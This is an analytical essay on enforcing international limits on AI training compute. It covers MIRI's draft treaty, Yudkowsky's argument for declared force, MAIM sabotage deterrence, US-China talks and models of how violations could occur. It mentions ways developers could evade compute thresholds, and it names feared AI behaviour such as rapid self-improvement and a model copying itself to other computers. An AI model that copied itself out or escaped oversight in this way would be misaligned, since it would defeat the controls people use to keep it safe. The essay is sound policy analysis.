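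Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results rather than for predicting text. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, but the objection is serious. Developers normally want high scores on tests of ability. Under a limit, they would want a model that scored badly but worked well, and they could build one if the measure covered only part of what the model can do.

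A limit on capability would also require inspectors to check data centres. They would have to confirm that the model they tested was the one the developer had trained and was using, and find any models the developer had not declared.

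## Could a limit on AI training be enforced between countries?

Inspectors can examine a data centre only where a government lets them in, and one country's limit on training does not bind developers in other countries. A developer facing a national limit could build its next data centre abroad, its researchers could join a foreign rival, or the rival could catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but everyone else could continue, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

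These figures are rough, and they cover only the time a rival would need to reach the present American level. After that, the rival might progress more slowly, because it would have no better American models to learn from. An American limit could not make China stop, but it would achieve more than most national limits, because China had less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and export controls could make it harder for developers to move their chips abroad.

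An international agreement would need a way for governments to verify each other's compliance and some response to any that cheated. Each major power would also need a reason to stay in, which depends largely on what its leaders believe. If they are convinced that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks) would kill everyone, they have no reason to build it in secret. If they see a 10% chance of disaster and a 90% chance of dominating their rivals, they might be tempted, especially if they suspect that a rival is already cheating.

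### The draft agreement

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their proposal is the most detailed so far. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. A technical body would run the system day to day, but either government could veto its decisions.

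The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. It also bans further training of existing models if that training uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main limit by mid-2025, and people could keep using them. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to disclose its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it began. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

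Scher and colleagues propose that any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building that inspectors could visit. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many H100s, running efficiently, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. They admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Chip factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

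The draft also restricts research, since better training methods would otherwise let developers build more capable models within the limit. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff between them.

Countries that joined could keep using AI chips under supervision, while those that stayed out would be unable to buy them and might face sanctions. A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment. A government that was leaving to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation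 Treaty. One remedy they mention is for the United States and China to install switches that would let each permanently shut down the other's clusters.

### From a question to an air strike

The draft sets out a series of responses to a suspected violation:

1. A member that suspects another tells it so. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge this and five days to explain.
2. The Executive Council can order an inspection of the suspected site, and the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.
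3. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require the country to give up chips, or call for sanctions.
4. As a last resort, members can take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

In an emergency, a member could go straight to force.

These deadlines are short for diplomacy, but an inspection would still come about a week after the first complaint. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need about 12 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors would arrive in time only if someone became suspicious within the first few days. Colossus 2 could reach the same total in about 11 minutes, so at the largest sites the agreement would have to rely on inspectors or equipment already there.

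The voting rules are a more serious weakness. Every Council member must consent to an inspection, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. But any member with credible evidence could use force without prior consent, and the Council would review the action afterwards. The American government could therefore be refused an inspection of a site it suspected, yet be allowed to bomb it. The draft does let both powers run their own intelligence efforts and share everything the technical body learns, which would settle some suspicions. But if the two governments wanted to rely on inspections, removing the right to refuse them would be safer.

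### Yudkowsky's case for declared force

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an agreement must include force. He distinguishes the violence of law, which people can predict and avoid by obeying, from the violence of bandits, which they cannot predict or avoid. He wants a ban on superintelligence to use only the first kind, with rules clear enough that force is hardly ever needed.

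He then argues that the ban has to apply everywhere. If a product harms only its customers, he would usually let them decide whether to use it, and if it harms people nearby, a city or country can make its own rules. He believes superintelligence would kill people on the other side of the planet, so a data centre in Iceland would be as dangerous to Americans as one in their own city. Stopping a single company or researcher would not help, because others would buy the chips and continue the work. He says attacks on AI companies by individuals would therefore be useless as well as wrong.

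Finally, governments would have to announce in advance what they were prepared to do. Yudkowsky imagines that North Korea, which he credits with about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds a secret data centre. He says the United States and China should tell it to shut the site down or see it destroyed with conventional weapons. He thinks North Korea would probably not respond with a nuclear attack, because it would know how that would end, but he would accept the risk. He wants the warning to be blunt because countries have started wars after misreading vague ones. He cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he took Britain's polite diplomatic language for weakness.

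His conclusion depends on his estimate of the danger. A government nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone could reasonably risk a nuclear attack to prevent it, but one that thought the danger was small or distant could accept everything he says about predictable law and still refuse to bomb anyone.

### Sabotage without a treaty

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence that could begin without a treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expected that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw the project as a threat to its survival. They argued that if every state knew this, none would openly try to dominate the others through superintelligence. States would threaten to wreck a project before it succeeded,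 rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

Sabotage could begin with hackers secretly corrupting a training run and escalate to physical attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that AI projects are easy targets because data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most developers have weak computer security, and a powerful state could cut off chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to tell each other which activities would provoke which responses, and to add inspections over time. Their main example of an unacceptable activity is a large number of AI systems designing the next generation of AI without human researchers.

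This trigger is closer to what people fear than a limit on the number of operations, but it is harder to see from outside. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the limits are unclear and that rivals could not monitor them. David Abecassis, who helped write the draft agreement, thinks AI systems might also improve themselves within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months to years. They add that greater openness would let states agree on earlier limits, and that a deterrent can work without an exact limit. For example, the United States has never defined precisely which cyberattacks would lead to a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid.

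According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MAIM also needs developers' security to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to watch the project and sabotage it. A developer that protected itself well against Chinese spies would therefore weaken the deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja warn states against hardening their projects in ways that could alarm a rival.

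### Would the threats be believed?

Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the RAND research institute, and his colleagues argue that even a believable threat of sabotage might fail to deter a state from building an AI system. The state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Suppose a government expects a finished system to be worth $1 trillion and still has to spend $100 billion to finish it. If sabotage would succeed four times out of five, carrying on is worth $200 billion on average, twice what it costs. Sabotage would have to succeed more than nine times out of ten to make stopping the better choice, unless the government also expected sanctions or some other loss.

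Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even if the state carried on. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would give other states a reason to do more. This argument defends MAIM fairly well as a way to slow a race, but less well as a way to enforce a limit that nobody may ever break.

Rivals may also doubt that a government would carry out its threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China, and that states have typically sabotaged each other in wartime. Wildeford is also sceptical of the plan in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and his co-author Oscar Delaney doubt that governments would see the danger early enough to consider such aggressive measures.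 Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already routinely spy on foreign AI projects and prepare cyberattacks.

Preparing an attack is much easier than deciding to launch one. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to be willing to use force once they understand the danger, and they may be right. But a government that threatened an attack before its leaders understood the danger would be bluffing, and a rival could probably tell from how that government treated its own AI companies.

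### Nuclear powers and mistaken accusations

In Yudkowsky's example of North Korea, the United States and China are on the same side. North Korea depends heavily on Chinese trade and would have little hope of surviving a war with both. If China broke the agreement, the United States would have to threaten a country with hundreds of nuclear weapons, and China would face the same problem if the United States cheated. Neither the draft nor MAIM solves this problem. Force, or the threat of it, could plausibly hold smaller countries to an agreement, but the United States and China would have to stay in mainly because they wanted to.

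*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could lead to nuclear escalation, particularly if the rivals disagree about how dangerous a project is or how likely an attack is. It also expects deterrence to work only for a time, because better chips and methods will make projects harder to stop. But it points out that an unrestrained race would raise the risk of escalation too. Hendrycks and Khoja make the same point and argue that a gradual series of announced steps is safer than sudden attacks by frightened governments. The comparison is persuasive if the alternative is a race for superintelligence that governments already regard as a national emergency, but less so if governments would otherwise not have noticed or cared.

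A government could also attack an innocent site. Suppose intelligence agencies watch 1,000 large industrial sites in a country, one of which hides a forbidden training run. If their methods had a 90% chance of flagging the guilty site and a 2% chance of flagging each innocent one, they would flag about 20 innocent sites on average. Each flagged site would then have only about a 4% chance of being guilty. Sending inspectors before any attack would solve the problem, and the draft's limit of 20 inspections a year would cover nearly all the flagged sites. Without a treaty, though, the country wouldn't have to let inspectors in.

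*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that states cannot see each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes war more likely, but they blame the race itself and see MAIM as a reason for rivals to become more open. MAIM could also make rivals more secretive, because a state that reveals where its data centres are helps its rival target them. Iran shut inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites after the strikes of 2025.

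### Who would restrain the enforcers?

The draft prohibits members from using a Protective Action to take territory, change a regime or gain resources. A member that used force would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and limit harm to civilians where practical. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an action that met these conditions.

However, the Council's "proactive" decisions need consensus. If these include rulings that a member has misused force, the United States and China could each block a ruling against themselves. The draft also treats any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. If a university went slightly over 10^24 FLOP without permission, another country could claim the right to act against it. The response would still have to be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out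 an air strike, but the attacking country would be the first to judge whether it was.

Critics also fear what governments would do at home with the power to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give one to ten people unrivalled power. Yudkowsky replies that the world slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a global tyranny, which some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought impossible. He adds that most people would never notice a law against spending billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal data centre.

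The nuclear comparison is good evidence that controls on a rare material need not oppress ordinary people. It is weaker evidence about controls on research, because an AI researcher may need only a laptop and an idea, and a ban on publishing ideas would affect many people who never intended to build anything dangerous. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay also questioned his trust in states, arguing that states that make exceptions for their own leaders often use violence unpredictably. Yudkowsky's case is strongest when several governments with different interests must agree that a violation has happened. MIRI's draft requires such agreement before an inspection but not before an attack.

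### What governments have agreed so far

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Their talks on AI in Beijing in May ended with nothing signed, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026). They agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (CBS News, 2026). A channel could help prevent a mistaken accusation from becoming a crisis, but it does not limit training runs.

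Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but did not go into a definition. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Compliance would be very hard to verify in any case, because the same software could recommend a target to an officer or attack it directly.

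Britain hopes to get a wider agreement when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" has four aims, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also wants international agreement before Britain passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

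The compact's independent checks would be a start on verification, but Burnham has not proposed a limit on training or a penalty for countries that ignore the compact. G20 declarations are not legally binding. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can lead but needs the support of the United States and China. That will be difficult to get, since Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

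None of these agreements and proposals includes a public means of enforcement. The American government does enforce rules on AI chips, which it tightened just before the Shenzhen summit, but they are meant to hold China back rather than uphold a limit both countries accept.

MIRI's draft describes how talks like these could lead to a treaty. The two governments would begin with joint declarations about how they will use AI, then open secure channels between officials and warn each other before large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI and the September channel resemble the earliest steps. Advance warning of training runs would be harder, because each government would have to get the information from its own companies and give it to its main rival.

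## How many actors could break a limit, and how many violations are too many?

A limit on training is easier to enforce if few people could break it, and how many could depends largely on how high governments set the limit. An H100 rents for about $2 an hour, according to Epoch AI. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million.

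A violator that expected a cloud company to report the run would have to buy chips instead. The table assumes the violator wants to finish in 90 days and pays $25,000 for each H100.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Cost of renting chips | H100s needed for a 90-day run | Price of those H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.4 million | 320 | $8 million |
| 10^25 | $14 million | 3,200 | $80 million |
| 10^26 | $140 million | 32,000 | $800 million |

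The rental figures look about right. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $50 million at $2 an hour.

But the table covers only the final run. In an older study of frontier models, Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs. Developers also run many experiments before they commit to a design, and in 2024 these experiments used more of OpenAI's research computing than the final runs did, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A violator could skip some of this work by copying published methods, but a realistic budget would probably be at least double the figures in the table.

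### Who has the money and the chips?

By mid-2025, 12 developers had publicly disclosed 33 models that Epoch AI believes took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The developers include the best-known American companies, Mistral in France, Huawei and ByteDance in China, and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also passed that threshold. It put only two of the 33, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, above 10^26 FLOP, and called its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

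These numbers are growing quickly. In 2025 Epoch AI projected 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If developers still averaged about three such models each, there would be roughly 40 to 110 of them.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled or rented chips.

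That leaves nearly a quarter of the total, or almost five million H100-equivalents. The owners include xAI, dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, ordinary businesses and national laboratories, according to Epoch AI. Divided evenly into clusters, these chips would be enough for about 150 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP, or 15,000 runs of 10^24. The number of owners capable of such a run is much lower, because a few of them hold a large part of the chips.

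Perhaps 20 to 40 companies and governments could therefore attempt a run of 10^26 FLOP today. A hundred or more could probably attempt 10^25, and well over a thousand could pay for 10^24, though fewer would have the staff to do it well. These are rough guesses, since nobody publishes a list of everyone who owns a few hundred chips. But enforcing a limit of 10^26 would clearly be a different kind of task from enforcing one of 10^24, because officials could know by name every organisation able to break the higher limit.

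### What makes the group larger?

The computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a training run that costs $140 million today would cost about $42 million in three years, even without better training methods.

A violator can also start from a model someone else has released. *Thomson* (2026) describes a project that adapted existing models and calculated the computation by the EU's method. For the larger model, two stages of reinforcement learning took about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or a little more than eight days on just over 200 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The same computation on rented H100s would cost about $250,000. The project was lawful, but it would have broken the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training in MIRI's draft agreement.

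A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI study. If an open-weight model could do AI research, anyone with a small cluster could use it to look for training methods that need less compute, without doing a large training run that inspectors might notice.

Barnett also worries about training spread over many small sites. Frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on it. Governments could monitor smaller clusters, but they would then have to inspect many more innocent owners.

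### How quickly does a fixed limit go out of date?

Better training methods weaken a limit even if nobody breaks it. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and training efficiency triples every year. In three years, a model with the same ability will take 10^26 divided by 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would prevent that model today but allow it in three years.

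| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed after one year (FLOP) | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 |

Until recently, the usual estimate was a tripling each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several measurements close to that, including one from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year.

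Newer estimates that include more recent models are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher looked at the models that reached a given score with the least computation and found gains of 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. He expected about 20 times for the following year.

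With chips also getting cheaper, a threefold yearly gain would cut the cost of matching today's $140 million run to about $1.6 million in three years. A tenfold yearly gain would cut it to about $42,000, which thousands of universities and many private individuals could afford.

There are good reasons to doubt that a tenfold yearly gain would continue under a ban. Ho finds his own estimate hard to reconcile with how little the basic design of models has changed. The language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2.

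Part of the explanation is probably better training data, including text written by larger models. Training on a larger model's output is called distillation, and an early example kept 97% of the larger model's ability with about 3% of the computation. But distillation needs a larger model to copy, so it helps people catch up with existing abilities and would not help a violator reach one that nobody had yet achieved. If a ban stopped developers from building larger models, violators would not have those models to copy.

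Some improvements also work better in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern model design with an older one. According to Epoch AI, the modern one was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, much of the measured progress came from making runs bigger, and a small violator would gain less from it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version of this pattern, in which abilities eventually stop improving once developers stop adding computing power. However, the 2025 paper's experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, a hundred million times less than a frontier run, so the pattern may not hold at the sizes a limit would cover.

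A limit would therefore probably slow the improvements in methods that weaken it, but nobody knows by how much. Governments could lower the limit as methods improved, or restrict research as MIRI's draft does. Each time they lowered it, more people could afford to break it. By the costs above, a tenfold reduction would make the cheapest forbidden run ten times cheaper.

### Does training computation still measure ability?

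A stronger objection is that the size of a training run no longer indicates much about what the model can do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that nearly every major AI law is based on the assumption that more pre-training produces better models. It cites reports that several leading developers were disappointed by their latest large runs, perhaps because the developers were short of good text. Developers were turning instead to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

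Later events gave him some support. GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on improving a smaller model after pre-training, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The best scores on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without such reasoning had improved by 6 points a year.

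A developer could stay under a limit by getting frontier abilities from a smaller training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to do this: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an already trained model, and letting the finished model compute for longer on each answer.

The best evidence for the other side comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026). *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* examines 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separates the effect of computation from the effects of shared progress and each company's own methods. Computation explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the top models. In this sample, the computation behind the top model rose almost 5,000-fold, while shared improvements in method contributed a factor of only 7.5. A group without many chips would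 therefore have found it very hard to reach the frontier.

Reaching a level that the frontier had already passed was much easier. The computation needed for a fairly low score on the same test fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included smaller ones. Even after allowing for release dates, some models used computation about 40 times as efficiently as others from the same company, so two models just under a limit could have very different abilities.

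The study does not fully answer Caputo. It ends in March 2025, when reasoning models were new, and it estimates computation from a model's size and the amount of its training text, which leaves out most later training. A better reply is that reinforcement learning also takes chips and time, and a law can count the computation it uses, as the EU's does. Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception to the growth in training computation, and thought GPT-6 would probably need more than GPT-4.5.

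The computation a model uses while answering is harder to include in a compute threshold, because it happens after training and may run on somebody else's chips. Barnett thinks dangerous amounts of it might still need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. *Beyond Training* calls compute thresholds "a useful pre-screen" but finds that they do not govern what happens after training. A ban that relied on a threshold alone would therefore miss some of the models it was meant to prevent.

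### A calculation with invented numbers

The number of capable actors has a large effect on whether a strict ban could hold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 actors could attempt a forbidden run, that each has a 2% chance of trying in any year, and that the authorities stop 90% of attempts. Each actor then has a 0.2% chance of succeeding in a given year (2% × 10%). The chance that none of the 20 succeeds in ten years is 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 67%, so the chance of at least one success is about 33%.

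In general, with N actors, T years, a yearly chance *a* that each attempts a violation and an interception rate *d*:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))^(N × T)

| Capable actors | Interception rate | Average number of successes in ten years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.04 | 4% |
| 200 | 90% | 4 | 98% |
| 200 | 99% | 0.4 | 33% |

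If the number of actors grew tenfold, the authorities would have to cut the share of attempts they miss by a factor of ten to keep the risk the same. To keep the risk below 5% for ten years with 200 actors, they would have to stop about 99.9% of attempts. Nobody knows what rate they could achieve, because inspectors have never tested their detection methods against a real attempt to hide a large training run.

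The formula also assumes the number of actors stays the same. If it began at 20 and grew by 30% a year, it would pass 200 in the tenth year, and with 90% interception the chance of at least one success would be about 82%. Stronger deterrence would help as much as better interception. If the threat of punishment halved the yearly chance of an attempt, the original 33% chance of a success would fall to 18%.

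The most questionable assumption is that actors are independent, so that one actor's success doesn't make another's more likely. In reality, they would be able to exploit the same weaknesses. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the monitoring equipment has a flaw that lets every violator through, and a 90% chance that it stops everyone. The interception rate is still 90% on average, but the chance of at least one success in ten years falls to about 10%, with either 20 actors or 200. However, if the flaw exists, 200 actors would commit about 40 successful violations in ten years, compared with an average of four if they were independent.

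Attempts to break a limit would probably also come in clusters, because a government that suspected a rival of cheating would be more likely to cheat too. One discovered violation could lead to several more, but it could also prevent some if it frightened governments into spending more on enforcement.

A single determined government could matter more than all the companies combined. If it had a 20% chance of trying to break the limit each year, and other states could stop it only half the time, it would have a 65% chance of succeeding within ten years. That chance depends mainly on whether other states would use sanctions or force, and very little on how many companies obey.

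In this calculation, success means only completing a training run. If one completed run in ten produced a dangerous system, the 33% chance of a successful violation would mean a 4% chance of a dangerous system. People who disagree about how many violations a limit could survive often disagree about how likely a completed run is to produce a dangerous system.

### Would one violation be too many?

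Yudkowsky believes that a ban on superintelligence would fail if anyone anywhere managed to build it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that a campaigner who stops one coal power station slightly reduces global warming, but that governments shutting down 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death a little.

This follows if superintelligence would kill everyone and if a violator could build it before anybody stopped the project. But a developer could break a limit on computation without building superintelligence. Dozens of existing models took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and none has caused a catastrophe. A limit set that low could still work despite some violations, because a violator would still be far from superintelligence.

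Suppose superintelligence would need 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, another invented number. A limit of 10^24 leaves a thousandfold margin, so somebody who secretly used 10^25 would break the law but still be a factor of 100 short of superintelligence. The margin would last about six years if efficiency tripled every year, or three years if it improved tenfold every year. Yudkowsky wants a conservative limit because nobody knows where the danger begins. A lower limit makes each violation less dangerous, but more people have enough compute to break it.

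*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* makes a related case against half-measures. Multinational companies legally avoid much of the tax that lawmakers meant them to pay, and the author thinks it would be unacceptable for companies to avoid an AGI ban to the same extent. She expects governments to choose a limit on computation because it is easy to measure, and company lawyers to find ways around it. She would rather ban specific abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, with limits as precise as the 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium used in nuclear monitoring. Her argument is most relevant to large companies that want to stay technically within the law, because a group that planned to break it secretly would have little use for loopholes.

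Other supporters of limits would accept some violations to gain time. The best-funded developers have most of the chips, so if they stopped, the remaining violators would have less hardware and fewer ideas to copy. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leader that stops and a follower six months behind. Following an earlier scenario, he assumes the follower would need 12 months to catch up. For that to be true, about 81% of the follower's initial progress must come from the leader's discoveries, which would run out after the leader stopped.

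Gan's model also shows how the delay could shrink. If both sides agree to pause but computing power keeps doubling every six months, a country that secretly restarts after two years could catch up in less than six months. His figures depend on invented inputs, but he seems right that the delay would shrink as computing power grows. Extra time is valuable only if people use it well, for instance to make AI safer or to negotiate a stronger agreement. If safety research needs access to larger models, as some opponents of a pause believe, the extra time would be less useful.

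Those opponents also argue that a pause some developers ignored could be worse than none. Careful developers would obey it, while those who carried on would tend to be the least worried about the danger. If chips kept getting cheaper during the pause, developers could suddenly train much larger models when it ended, and safety researchers would have less time to adjust. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause on its own.

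Gan finds some support for this. In his example, certain rules that make the leader safer raise the risk for the world, because the follower catches up late in development, when the models are most dangerous. The argument assumes that careless developers can overtake careful ones. That is plausible if one country pauses alone for years and its main rival doesn't. It is much less plausible if the limit covers everyone with 30,000 chips and the violators have only a few thousand. A short pause could end before the violators caught up, if governments were willing to end it.

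Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, oppose restricting advanced AI to a few actors. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that such a policy will fail because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of reaching any given ability keeps falling. They also fear that it would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few companies. They want society to become more resilient to dangerous uses of AI, whoever has the models. For example, an email filter can block a fraudulent message no matter which model wrote it.

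Their view depends on AI spreading through the economy over decades, so that people have time to find and repair weaknesses. They doubt that a single system could suddenly overpower everyone else. If they are right, a few violations of a training limit would do little harm, but the limit would also achieve little. If one system could do irreversible damage within days, email filters and similar defences would not be enough.

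Barnett agrees with them that rules based on computation will probably stop working if training methods keep improving, for example once a single consumer chip can train a dangerous model. But he fears the kind of system they consider unlikely, so unlike them he wants governments to act early. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and he thinks governments may recognise the point of no return only after passing it. He recommends selling fewer chips to small buyers and offering them cloud computing instead, so the chips stay in large data centres where inspectors could find them.
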